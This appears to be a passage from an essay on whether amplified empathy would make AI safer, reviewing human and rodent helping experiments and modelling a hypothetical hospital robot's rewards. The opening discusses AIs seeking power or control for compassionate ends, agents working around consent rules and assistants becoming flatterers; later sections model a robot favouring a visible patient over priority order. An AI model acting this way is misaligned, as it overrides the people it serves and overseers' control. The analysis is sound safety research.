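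Strong compassion for everyone, if concerned with the long term, raises the last of these. Power is useful for almost any goal, including relieving suffering. Carlsmith thinks even an AI with perfectly correct long-term values would have reason to take control, and a more intense desire for others' welfare would make control more valuable to it.

In the worked example, Carlsmith's proposal would replace the penalty of 15 with a flat refusal to sedate anyone without consent. If looking away is still blocked, treatment would then be best at every *w* above 0.75. But Carlsmith admits that an agent that pursues outcomes will look for ways around any such rule. A robot that may not sedate an unwilling patient might persuade him to consent, and the larger *w* is, the harder it will try. Carlsmith also admits that alien motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He is more hopeful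 about AIs of intermediate ability, especially where people restrict what they can do, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to restrain machines smarter than we are.

Byrnes prefers to start from the human pattern because people know a good deal about how human motives go wrong, which makes failures easier to predict. He also expects an AGI designed as a helpful assistant to become a flatterer. But Byrnes and Carlsmith both rely on motives about conduct to restrain motives about outcomes. Byrnes would draw that restraint from pride and Carlsmith from a disposition to follow instructions. Neither has shown that it would hold against a concern for others' welfare stronger than any person has felt.

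## Evidence that stronger empathy produces more helping

Psychologists have often studied what people do when they can walk away from someone who is suffering. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, designed the best-known of these experiments. They are the best evidence that proponents of empathic AI have that one form of empathy makes people help.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

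Batson and four colleagues published the first experiment in 1981. Each of the 44 participants, all women studying introductory psychology, watched a videotape of an actress, believing that she was a student named Elaine, shown live on closed-circuit television. Elaine was trying to memorise numbers while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. She found the shocks hard to bear, and explained that she had fallen onto an electric fence as a child. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

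Batson's team varied how easily the observer could leave. Half the women had agreed to watch only the first two of ten trials, which had already ended, while the other half would have to watch all ten. The team also varied how much concern the observer was likely to feel for Elaine, by showing her a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests either matched or clashed with her own.

An observer who wants to end her own discomfort should help if she would otherwise have to keep watching, and leave if she can. An observer who wants Elaine to be better off should help in both cases, because leaving does nothing for Elaine.

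| Share who offered to take the shocks | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from the observer | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to the observer | 91% | 82% |

Each percentage comes from only 11 women. Being able to leave easily reduced the number of helpers from seven to two when Elaine seemed different from the participants, but made almost no difference when she seemed similar.

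Similarity may have effects besides arousing concern, so the team manipulated the emotions more directly in a second experiment. Every observer took a placebo pill. The team told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they attributed their tenderness towards Elaine to the pill and interpreted the rest of their reaction as distress. The team told others that it would make them uneasy, so they attributed their distress to the pill and interpreted the rest as concern. When leaving was easy, 33 per cent of the women who thought they felt mainly distress offered to help, compared with 83 per cent of those who thought they felt mainly concern.

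*Altruism*, an article in the magazine In-Mind, reports that more than half a dozen experiments have tested this logic, and that people with little empathic concern consistently help less when escape is easy. The results favour compassion as a value target and count against personal distress, much as Byrnes's account of looking away would predict. But they only show how much people help. Elaine was the only person in need, so participants could not have helped the wrong person, as people did in Batson's later experiments on unfair allocation.

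In 1983, Batson's group told some observers that the shocks were clearly painful. Even those who reported mostly concern then tended to leave rather than help if they could. Batson's explanation was that when helping demands a lot, people turn their attention back to themselves.

### Concern or oneness

The women who helped Elaine may have had less obvious selfish motives. Over the following decade, Batson's group tested several, including the wish to avoid disapproval, guilt or sadness and the wish to share in the victim's relief, and argued that none of them explained the results. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, was unconvinced. Ruling out a different selfish motive in each situation leaves open the possibility that some other selfish motive was at work.

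Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed a rival cause, oneness, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997). They argued that when we take the perspective of someone close to us, we see part of ourselves in that person, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. They asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member had just lost their apartment. The students chose among seven offers of help, from nothing to a rent-free home. They also rated their empathic concern, and showed how much oneness they felt by picking a pair of overlapping circles and rating how readily they would use the word "we".

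Both ratings predicted the size of the offer, with a correlation of 0.45 for concern and 0.76 for oneness. Concern still predicted it after Cialdini's team controlled for sadness and distress, but predicted almost nothing once they also controlled for oneness. Oneness uniquely accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in offers, and concern for less than half of one per cent. Two further studies, with 337 students in total, found the same pattern for people who needed help making a phone call and for children orphaned by someone's death.

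Batson replied in the same issue of the journal with *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging* (Batson, 1997). His group told students about a young woman in need, who attended either their own university or a rival one, and instructed half of them to imagine her feelings and half to stay objective. Students who felt more empathy were more willing to help her, whichever university she attended, and none of three measures of merging with her could explain the link. Cialdini's group answered in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that Batson had neither properly measured selfish motives for helping nor removed them all at the same time. They concluded that empathy by itself leads at best to superficial helping.

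Each study's design favored the team's own explanation. Cialdini's team varied how close the relationship was and then asked about oneness in terms that nearly describe a close relationship, so it is unsurprising that oneness predicted the offers. Batson's students all heard about a stranger, which left less room for oneness to vary. Both teams recorded what students said they were willing to do, which is weaker evidence than an offer to take real shocks.

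For an AI designer, it matters much more whom a motive leads the AI to help than whether the motive is selfless in the philosophical sense. Help that depends on a sense of oneness will go mostly to those who are already close. In Cialdini's third study, which weighted help by how much it would demand of the helper, family members could expect somewhat more help than near strangers with a phone call and about four times as much after an eviction. Empathic concern might extend further. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, a 2009 essay for the National Humanities Center, Batson traces empathy for strangers to parental nurturance rather than a sense of similarity. If he is right, the maternal instinct Hinton proposes can extend beyond the family, though that isn't guaranteed.

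Batson and others often raise empathy by telling people to imagine how someone feels, but this does not reliably produce more help. In a repeat of one of the older experiments with 280 undergraduates, the instruction changed what the students reported feeling, mostly as expected, but had no significant effect on how much they volunteered, although students who felt more concern did volunteer more. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes three experiments in which 1,188 people learned by trial and error which of two options earned more for a real person in need. Attempts to increase their empathy made no difference to how well they learned. This task comes closer than most to measuring competent help, because participants could not earn anything for the other person through good intentions alone.

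The escape experiments remain good evidence that concern and distress lead to different behaviour. The later failures make it less certain that increasing people's concern, at least by instruction, leads them to help more. People who feel more concern may help more for some other reason, or a brief instruction may have too little effect.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Fewer than 350 Americans a year donate a kidney to a stranger. The operation is painful and carries some risk, and the donor receives nothing for it. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied these donors for years, and her group's results are the scientific basis for AE Studio's interest in self-other overlap.

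O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019) scanned 29 donors and 28 other people for *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*. Each participant watched a stranger wait for and then receive painful pressure on the thumbnail, watched again after being told to imagine the stranger's feelings, and then received the pressure themselves. The researchers trained a program to distinguish a person's brain activity during pain from the same person's activity without pain, then tested whether it could also detect when that person was watching the stranger in pain. Higher accuracy indicated that the person's brain activity was more similar when feeling pain and when watching the stranger in pain.

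The patterns in parts of the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex were more alike in donors than in the other participants. In the insula, this was also true during the fearful wait before the pain. After participants were told to empathise, the groups no longer differed for pain, but a difference for fear remained. Ordinary people can apparently match donors' response to a stranger's pain when asked, but donors respond this way unprompted. These findings concern only the response to suffering, as nobody in the scanner had a chance to help. The donors also did not rate the stranger's pain as any worse than the others did.

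Other work by Marsh's group measures generosity. In a social discounting task, people list the 100 people closest to them and choose repeatedly between keeping money and giving some to the person at a certain place on the list. Most people give up less as the distance grows, roughly in line with a simple formula:

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here *v* is the amount someone would give up for the person at place *N*, V₀ is the undiscounted value, and *k* is the rate at which generosity falls with distance. Suppose V₀ is $80. Someone with a *k* of 0.05 would give up about $76 for the closest person and $13 for the hundredth. Someone with a *k* a quarter as large would give up about $79 and $36. The two people differ mainly in how much they would give up for strangers.

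That ratio is close to the measured one. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, found that people who had given a kidney to a stranger discounted at about a quarter of the rate of ordinary people, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. Liver donors, humanitarian aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone they knew also discounted less than ordinary people. Marrow donors and people with medals for heroic rescues did not differ significantly from ordinary people.

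An earlier experiment by Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and others bears directly on Cialdini's theory. It compared 21 donors with 39 other people (Hospital + Healthcare, *Love thy stranger*, 2017). Participants placed figures on a screen to show how close they felt to relatives, friends and strangers, and donors placed strangers as far away as the others did. Yet donors valued a stranger's welfare about as much as the others valued a good acquaintance's, as Kalenscher (2017) pointed out in a commentary. "They actually just value strangers differently," Vekaria told Georgetown University (2017). So although donors' brains represent a stranger's pain more like their own, donors do not feel closer to strangers than other people do. Self-other overlap in AE Studio's sense is evidently separate from oneness in Cialdini's sense.

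Kalenscher noted some weaknesses. The money was imaginary, and the donors presumably knew that the researchers were studying them for their altruism and may have behaved accordingly. Empathic concern explained only a small part of the differences in generosity.

The personality results are a reason to doubt that amplifying empathy would produce such people. Rhoads and colleagues gave questionnaires to 347 altruists of six kinds and 207 other people. The most consistent difference was in honesty-humility, a reluctance to gain at others' expense, on which altruists scored higher in five of the six groups. In four groups, the altruists also reported less personal distress. No other trait, including empathy, distinguished more than three groups. *Is costly punishment altruistic* reports no difference between kidney donors and others in total self-reported empathy. However, that total normally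 includes personal distress, so greater concern and lower distress could cancel each other out.

### Whether the help is better directed

Most of these measures show that altruists give more, or give to more distant people. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) also examined whether the help does the most good. The study compared 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, 119 effective altruists and 176 people from the general population. The organ donors scored highest on empathy, and the effective altruists scored highest on most tests of reasoning. The effective altruists were worse than the general population at recognising emotions in written statements.

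In one task, participants divided money between more and less effective causes over 16 rounds. Both groups of altruists favoured the effective causes more than the general population did. Within each altruist group, people with higher empathy scores chose effective causes more often, even after controlling for reasoning ability. This is the best evidence that empathy and well-directed help can occur together, and it counts against Bloom's view that empathy hinders such help.

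But the association did not reach significance in the general population, where empathy predicted generosity and a wider circle of concern but not a preference for effective causes. The empathy score combined empathic concern, the ability to identify one's own emotions, and low scores on two psychopathy scales, so it was not mainly a measure of shared feeling. Because it partly measured low callousness, it would predict kindness almost by definition. Law and colleagues did not manipulate empathy or reasoning, so they present both only as possible causes.

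Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 kidney donors with 58 other people. The donors agreed more with the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally, but were no more willing to accept harming one person to benefit others. Reassuringly, at least in these donors, unusually wide concern did not come with a greater willingness to use the kind of coercion the hospital robot used.

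### Psychopathy, and what comparisons can show

People with psychopathic traits look like the donors' opposites in several respects. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* reports that donors are more sensitive than usual to fearful faces and people with psychopathy are less sensitive, with matching differences in the amygdala. The right amygdala is larger than average in donors, and the review *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that the amygdala is smaller in psychopathy. The review also describes donors as less responsive than usual to anger, so not all of their emotional responses are stronger.

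Comparisons of people with psychopathy and kidney donors do not justify placing everyone on a single scale between the two, or imagining an AI further along it than any donor. Psychopathy involves poor control of conduct as well as a lack of concern, and differences in the frontal cortex as well as the amygdala. Donors differ from other people in honesty and humility. Any of these differences could affect helping independently of empathy. Donation is also a single decision, and the donors' brains were scanned only afterwards, when the experience may have changed them. Finally, transplant centres accept only some volunteers, and tend to turn away those who seem unstable.

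Studies of infants at least measure sensitivity to others' fear before they measure helping. Tobias Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, has found that babies who pay more attention to fearful faces are more likely to help at 14 months. But something else, such as a secure attachment to a parent, could cause both the early sensitivity and the later helping.

Neuroscientist Valeria Gazzola described one of her group's experiments on psychopathy at a workshop that the US National Academies summarised in *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025). People with psychopathy showed weaker activity than others in empathy-related circuits while watching emotional scenes, but could raise it when the researchers told them to, so they had the capacity but did not normally use it. An AI built with a mechanism for empathy could likewise have all the right representations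 but no inclination to act on them.

### Changing the response directly

People whose brains respond more strongly to others' pain often do not help more, as they should if a stronger shared response caused more help. *Modeling Morality in 3-D* discusses an experiment by Molly Crockett and others in which people could earn money by giving electric shocks to themselves or to someone else. Many gave up more money to spare the other person than to spare themselves. The strength of their empathic pain response did not predict who did so, but a weaker response to money earned by hurting someone else, in a part of the brain that registers value, did. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* describes people who gave most to newborns in urgent need of care. Brain regions for empathic pain were active during the task, but their activity was unrelated to this preference.

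*Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2015) reports that a general tendency towards empathic concern predicted who would make sacrifices for someone in distress, while a tendency towards personal distress did not. The sacrifices were associated with activity in brain regions involved in attachment and caregiving.

All of these findings are correlations. Claus Lamm's group at the University of Vienna has come closer to a causal test by reducing the shared response. A placebo that people believe to be a strong painkiller dulls both their own pain and their empathy for someone else's, and a drug that blocks the brain's natural opioids reverses both effects. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (2022), Helena Hartmann, Lamm and others let people squeeze a hand grip to reduce the shocks that another person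 would receive. The 45 people on the placebo squeezed less hard than 45 others, and they also chose to help less often when the effort required was lowest. Reducing sensitivity to pain therefore reduced helping, but this doesn't show that increasing it would produce more help, because a normal amount of shared pain may be necessary for helping without any extra being useful.

Brain stimulation is a more direct intervention. Selene Gallo and colleagues, in *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour* (2018), showed people someone whose hand had just been slapped, and let them give up money to soften the next slap. People normally gave more when the pain looked worse, but magnetic stimulation of the brain area that represents the hand weakened this link. The result therefore concerns how people direct their help, since they seem to use the shared response to judge how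 much help someone needs. But the stimulation disrupted this response, and improving it would be much harder.

Other researchers have stimulated regions less closely tied to feeling. Rhoads's *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* sets out two explanations of the donors' generosity. Either donors use the temporoparietal junction in an effort to overcome selfishness, or they value strangers more in the first place. Alexander Soutschek and colleagues tested the first idea on ordinary people in 2016. Disrupting the temporoparietal junction with magnetic pulses made people less generous, particularly towards those they felt distant from, and made them worse at taking another person's viewpoint. So in ordinary people, some generosity to strangers depends on cognitive empathy.

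The most encouraging stimulation result comes from a study by Jie Hu and colleagues, published in *PLOS Biology* in February 2026. In it, 44 people each made 540 decisions about dividing money with a partner. They were slightly more generous when a weak alternating current synchronised fast rhythms in their frontal and parietal lobes than when it synchronised a slower rhythm, even when generosity left them with less than the partner. According to a mathematical model of their choices, they gave more weight to the partner's share under the fast rhythm. The increase in helping was real but small, and it occurred only while the current flowed. The partner was not suffering, so the experiment raised altruism without any sign that it raised empathy. The study did not test different current strengths, so nobody knows whether more current would produce more generosity.

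### Switching circuits on and off in rodents

Researchers can control an animal's brain much more precisely. With optogenetics, they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off through an optical fibre.

Monique Smith, Naoyuki Asada and Robert Malenka used this method in *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain and analgesia* (2021). A healthy bystander mouse that spent an hour with a mouse in pain became more sensitive to pain itself. This transfer depended on a pathway from the anterior cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Silencing the pathway prevented the transfer, and activating it made the bystander's increased sensitivity last longer. The transfer of fear between mice depended on a different pathway, from the cingulate to the amygdala. The experiment is a nearly pure case of amplifying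 affective empathy, but it amplified the bystander's own pain and did not show that the bystander helped the other mouse.

Mice lick one another's wounds, which seems to help the injured animal cope with the pain. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mingmin Zhang, Weizhe Hong (University of California, Los Angeles) and others found that they could increase or reduce this licking by activating or silencing neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex. The mice licked the injury itself, whereas they groom a merely stressed companion all over, and the two behaviours corresponded to different patterns of neural activity. Of all the circuit experiments, this one comes closest to showing an increase in the right kind of help. However, each mouse had only one companion and never had to choose which of several needed help most.

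Hong's group had earlier identified neurons in the medial amygdala that drive comforting. Activating them made mice groom their companions, and silencing them reduced the grooming that distressed companions normally receive. More recently, the group reported rescue-like behaviour, also driven by the medial amygdala, in which mice made intense physical contact with unconscious mice and groomed them around the head, which helped them come round sooner. These findings are much stronger evidence that identifiable circuits cause helping than anything from human brain scans. They do not show that a mouse cares how its companion feels, and an engineer who copied a grooming circuit might get the behaviour with no concern behind it. Hong told the National Academies workshop that researchers need to separate the neural processes behind empathy, compassion and helpful behaviour.

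In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), Julen Hernandez-Lallement, Gazzola and colleagues measured how much food rats would give up to avoid hurting another rat. Each rat could press either of two levers for food. When the lever a rat preferred began to shock its neighbour, many rats used it less, though some hardly changed. Inactivating the anterior cingulate cortex reduced this reluctance. Rats held back even when the harmful lever gave twice as much food as the other, but not when it gave three times as much.

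### Beyond the normal range

None of these experiments tested empathy well above the level of the most empathic people. Batson's compared low and high concern within the ordinary range, and Hartmann and Gallo weakened or disrupted the response. The kidney donors are the closest to a natural experiment at the upper end, but they are distinguished by a combination of traits. They respond strongly to a stranger's fear but report little distress of their own, and they are unusually unwilling to exploit people. Strengthening only someone's response to others' fear would not make them a donor, and it might increase their distress.

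One study in mice did test something like a dose, with worrying results. Before he identified the neurons that drive comforting, Hong worked with David Anderson at the California Institute of Technology on a broader class of inhibitory neurons in the same part of the amygdala. They reported in 2014 that gentle stimulation of these neurons led male mice to groom or mount a companion, while stronger stimulation made them attack it. The broader class probably mixes cells with different functions, which may be why a more selective method later produced grooming without violence. That makes Byrnes's hope of separating compassion from spite look more realistic. But someone who had tested only gentle stimulation would have mistaken the whole group of cells for a comforting circuit and expected stronger stimulation to produce more comforting.

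Felix Warneken, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has found that toddlers help adults without any reward from about 18 months, but that children who are rewarded for helping do it less once the rewards stop. Power may be less of a danger than the pessimists in Byrnes's debate suppose, at least among monkeys. Steve Chang of Yale University told the same workshop that dominant monkeys tend to be more generous towards subordinates, provided there is enough to go round. Hong has not seen this generosity in mice.

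## Experiments on identified victims and large numbers

In Batson's escape experiments, participants could help only one person, Elaine. Real helpers usually have to choose whom to help. A nurse who spends an extra hour with one patient has an hour less for the others, so a motive that makes her kinder to that patient may also make her less fair to the rest. In 1995, Batson and three colleagues published two experiments that gave people this kind of choice.

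### The girl on the waiting list

In one experiment, participants heard an interview with a terminally ill ten-year-old girl. The researchers told some of them to "imagine how the child feels" and others to "take an objective perspective to what is described", as worded in *Feeling No Pain*, The American Scholar's review of Bloom's *Against Empathy*. Participants could then ask to move the girl up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children with a higher assessed priority. The philosopher Peter Singer reports in *Baby seals, vaccine refuseniks and the trouble with empathy* (2016) that three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings made this request, compared with one-third of those who tried to be objective.

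Moving one child up the list moves others down, so the instruction to empathise did not increase the number of children treated. It led about 42 more participants in every hundred to put the girl ahead of children with stronger claims. The review strongly criticises Bloom's book but accepts this experiment as convincing evidence that empathy can mislead people.

In the other experiment, participants played supervisors who assigned workers to tasks. Those who felt empathy for one worker tended to favour that worker, even though they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy evidently outweighed their idea of fairness without changing it.

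*Two Threats to the Common Good* (Batson, Ahmad and colleagues, 1999) compared this favouritism with ordinary selfishness. Some participants could give resources either to a group or to themselves. Others could give them either to the group or to one member for whom the researchers had induced empathy. When the decision was private, selfishness and empathy reduced the group's share by similar amounts. When it was public, selfishness no longer reduced the share significantly, but empathy still did. This casts doubt on Byrnes's hope that a wish for approval will restrain sympathy, since people seem to expect little blame for favouring someone they pity.

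Inducing empathy can also make people give more. According to *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, participants dividing real money with a stranger normally followed norms of equal division, but they gave away more than 70 per cent after seeing the recipient suffer and being induced to feel empathy. *Paradoxes of person‐centred care*, a discussion paper on health care, argues that a hospital carer with too much empathy for one patient may unintentionally treat others unjustly.

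However, telling people to imagine someone's feelings has not always changed how much they help. A third of the participants who tried to be objective still moved the girl up the list, perhaps because hers was the only voice they had heard.

### One starving child or millions

The other children on Batson's list were individuals, but many people who need help are known only as statistics or have not yet come to harm. When a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003) point out in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that this money could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care. Psychologists call this preference for a particular person over unidentified or statistical victims the identified victim effect, and researchers have since looked for it in language models.

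A named child differs from a statistic in many ways, and donors might be responding to her age or her face. Small and Loewenstein therefore removed such details and varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen. They gave each of 76 students $10, and half then lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost. Students who drew their recipient's number before deciding on an amount gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it just afterwards gave $2.12. No one learned who the recipient was. In a second experiment, 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh could donate to a house for a needy family. They gave $2.93 if the charity had already selected the family and $2.33 if it was about to.

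The best-known experiment on the effect is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children and a chance to donate real money to the charity. One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Another gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Half the participants first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

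| Average gift out of $5 | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Famine statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. Gifts to her also fell when the researchers encouraged analytic thinking in other ways. Adding the statistics to her story reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43, and people who did arithmetic beforehand gave her less than people who answered questions about feelings. None of these methods significantly increased giving to the statistical victims.

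In these experiments, careful reasoning of the kind Bloom recommends made people less willing to help one child without making them more willing to help the rest. Small and colleagues suggest that appeals built around a single child may be a second-best solution, since they distort where aid goes but raise more of it. They also cite a case in which reflection made people more generous. Distracted liberals were less willing to subsidise drugs for AIDS patients who seemed to blame for their infection than for those who did not, but liberals who had time to think were equally willing to help both groups.

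The evidence that sympathy explains the difference in gifts is weaker. Participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between the Rokia and statistics conditions. The ratings correlated more strongly with gifts to Rokia (0.55) than with gifts in the other conditions (0.33 to 0.39), but this is only suggestive. Some donors may have reasoned that five dollars could feed one girl but would make no noticeable difference to a famine. The arithmetic experiment counts against this explanation, since doing sums about moving objects should not change anyone's view of what five dollars can achieve.

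Misdirected sympathy can also waste help. Loewenstein and Small describe how Americans rushed to give blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though hospitals needed no more than usual, and how a large surplus had to be destroyed.

### One child or eight

Rokia was both identified and a single victim, and either fact could explain the donations. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied the two separately. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem how much they would give towards a drug for either one dying child or eight. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) either way, so each shekel given to the group went towards saving eight times as many lives. Some students were also told more about the children than others.

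| Average offer in shekels | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Students offered almost twice as much for one child with a photograph as for eight. Photographs and names made no significant difference to offers for the group. Kogut and Ritov propose that people are more likely to take one victim's perspective than eight victims' because they perceive an individual as a coherent whole and process information about groups differently. But each version had only about 31 readers, and their offers varied widely. With all versions combined, offers for one child and for eight did not differ significantly.

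Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and others argued in 2014 that compassion may start to fade with the second victim. They also found that describing several children as a single unit could reverse the decline. Researchers use the term compassion fade for two patterns. In the stronger one, a larger group receives less in total than one person does. In the weaker one, the total stays level or grows more slowly than the group, so each victim receives less. Kogut and Ritov's students showed the weaker pattern in every version of the experiment, but the stronger one only when they saw photographs. When given no details, they offered 47 shekels for a single child and between five and six shekels for each child in the group.

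*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, reports a negative effect of the number of victims.

Identifying a victim may also have a benefit. A later paper, *How far is the suffering?* (Kogut, Ritov and colleagues, 2018), reports an experiment in which 215 Israeli students imagined that a sick child lived in their neighbourhood, in their town or somewhere in their country. Students offered to donate less to an anonymous child as the distance grew, but not to a child with a name and a picture. A survey of 135 Italians after the 2016 Amatrice earthquake gave a similar result for how distant people felt from the disaster, but not for their actual distance from it. So a vivid individual might extend empathy to strangers while still drawing it away from larger numbers. The groups were small, and the researchers used a lenient one-tailed test for their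 main prediction.

### What larger studies found

The identified victim effect already looked weaker by 2016, when Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments. They found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation in helping. The correlation was close to zero in the three largest studies, including one with 12,802 participants, where it was 0.004.

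Publication bias could produce this pattern. If journals prefer positive results, a small experiment is likely to be published only when chance has made its effect look large. Averaging the published results then exaggerates the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with methods that try to correct for this, and the estimated correlation fell to 0.002. On their analysis, the data were about 15 times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

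Lee and Feeley found the effect more reliable in certain circumstances, such as when the victim was a single photographed child who was poor and not to blame. The appeal for Rokia fits that description closely. But when Maier's team ran a large replication of the Rokia experiments, with preregistered methods and analysis, they found no identified victim effect, so there was nothing for a lesson to correct. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt to repeat the study.

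Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, which had used 112 students. They recruited 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 after preplanned exclusions. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and a photograph, and said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details, alone or in combination, made a significant difference to the amounts offered or to participants' ratings of their own distress and compassion. Only nationality mattered, with participants offering less for identified children described as Russian than for those described as American.

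Both replications used imaginary money, while Small and colleagues used real money. This could matter because people can offer whatever sounds decent when the gift costs them nothing. Majumder's participants offered about three dollars in every condition, more than the average real gift to Rokia. More than a third of those who read about identified American children offered the full five dollars, so they could not have offered more for eight children, and this limit may have hidden a difference. But imaginary money cannot explain everything, because Kogut and Ritov first found their effect with it. Majumder's team also slightly distorted the photographs, which may have made the children less vivid.

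The two experiments by Small and Loewenstein used real money and made a very clean comparison, but their results were only modestly significant. A large experiment with real donations could settle whether any of the effect remains. Until someone runs one, the claim that a single identified victim generally attracts more help than many is doubtful, and designers should not treat it as an established fact about empathy.

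The failed replications are much less reassuring about whether people respond to the number of victims. Participants offered about as much to save one child as to save eight when the total cost was the same, and they reported no more compassion for eight than for one. Majumder and colleagues note that someone who cared about each child equally should give more to the group, and they find it strange that their participants didn't. The upper limits on the donation and on the seven-point rating scales explain some of this, but Kogut and Ritov's students could name any sum and still did not offer more for eight children. Each participant also saw only one version, so nobody knowingly valued one life the same as eight. In another experiment by Kogut and Ritov, people who could compare a single victim with a group gave similar amounts to each, though they gave less overall.

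None of these replications tested Batson's result either, which was that people who imagined a girl's feelings moved her up a waiting list. People could do that even if they never give more to a named child than to an unnamed one.

### Whether people choose not to feel

If people really do feel too little for large groups, one explanation, from Slovic and others, is that human feelings can respond to an individual but not to an aggregate. Attention may be part of the reason. *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy* concludes that attention helps produce sympathy, and nobody can attend closely to a million people.

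In 2011, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed a different explanation, that people expect the needs of a large group to be overwhelming and so dampen their feelings before they can grow. They tested this in three experiments. In the first, people felt less compassion for several victims than for one only if they expected to be asked for a donation. In the second, the drop appeared only in people skilled at controlling their emotions. In the third, the researchers told some participants to dampen their feelings and others to let themselves experience them, and only those told to dampen them felt less compassion for several victims than for one.

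These results are hard to reconcile with a limit on how much people can feel, because neither the prospect of paying nor skill at controlling emotions should lower that limit. Participants' moment-by-moment ratings of their emotions also suggested that they never let their feelings for the group build up in the first place. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* gives this view some indirect support. In environmental appeals, compassion faded only among non-environmentalists, which suggests that caring enough about a cause can prevent the fade.

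But Cameron and Payne were explaining a drop in compassion that the 2024 replication did not find. Their theory can partly explain that result, since Majumder's participants had only imaginary money to lose and so had little reason to protect themselves. However, if self-protection were the only thing limiting compassion, participants should have felt more for eight children than for one, and they reported no increase. The rating scale could have hidden an increase, because its highest rating was "very much". Still, some insensitivity to numbers may remain even when helping costs nothing.

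Both explanations may be partly right, but neither has to apply to everyone, since empathy and well-directed help went together in the altruists whom Law and colleagues studied. Those altruists, however, had already shown that they were willing to make a large sacrifice to help.

### What a larger empathic reward would do

The two explanations imply different things for an AI. In a hypothetical example, the hospital robot can spend an hour helping either the one patient in front of it or eight patients on another ward whom it knows only from a list. Each patient it helps would gain 10 units of welfare. If feelings respond mainly to individuals in view, the robot might give the visible patient full weight and each patient on the list a tenth of that. With an empathy weight of *w*, helping the visible patient is then worth 10*w* to the robot, and helping the other eight is worth 8*w* in total.

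The robot stays with the visible patient at every value of *w*, although leaving would do eight times as much good. Amplification multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger, but it widens the gap between them, which is 2*w*. If designers add a penalty of 5 for ignoring the order of need, the robot goes to the other ward as long as *w* is below 2.5. Above that, its empathy for the visible patient outweighs the penalty, much as empathy outweighed fairness for Batson's participants.

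Amplification could still help the patients on the list when nobody else needs the robot. If the robot has a spare hour and visiting the other ward lowers its reward by 4 units, it will go once *w* exceeds 0.5. When it has to choose between patients, the result depends on how much weight it gives to those it cannot see. If each patient on the list counted for a fifth instead of a tenth, the eight would be worth 16*w* and the robot would go to them at any positive *w*.

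On Cameron and Payne's account, the robot could care about everyone on the list but would have a reason not to. Suppose that thinking about *n* suffering patients lowers its reward by *wn* units, where *w* is the strength of its empathy, and that damping its feelings lowers its reward by a fixed 20 units. It will damp them whenever *wn* is greater than 20. Stronger empathy therefore reduces the number of patients it can think about without damping its feelings, from 20 at a *w* of 1 to five at a *w* of 4.

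If the robot's concern is limited because it damps its own feelings, preventing the damping would let its concern grow in proportion to the number of patients, and amplification would strengthen it for all of them. This may be difficult, since Byrnes expects an agent to drift towards relief without deciding to. If patients on a list trigger little feeling in the first place, preventing the damping would achieve nothing, and designers would have to change what triggers the robot's concern. A machine might be able to attend to thousands of people individually, which no nurse can do, but designers would have to build it to treat each of them as a person rather than an entry in a table.

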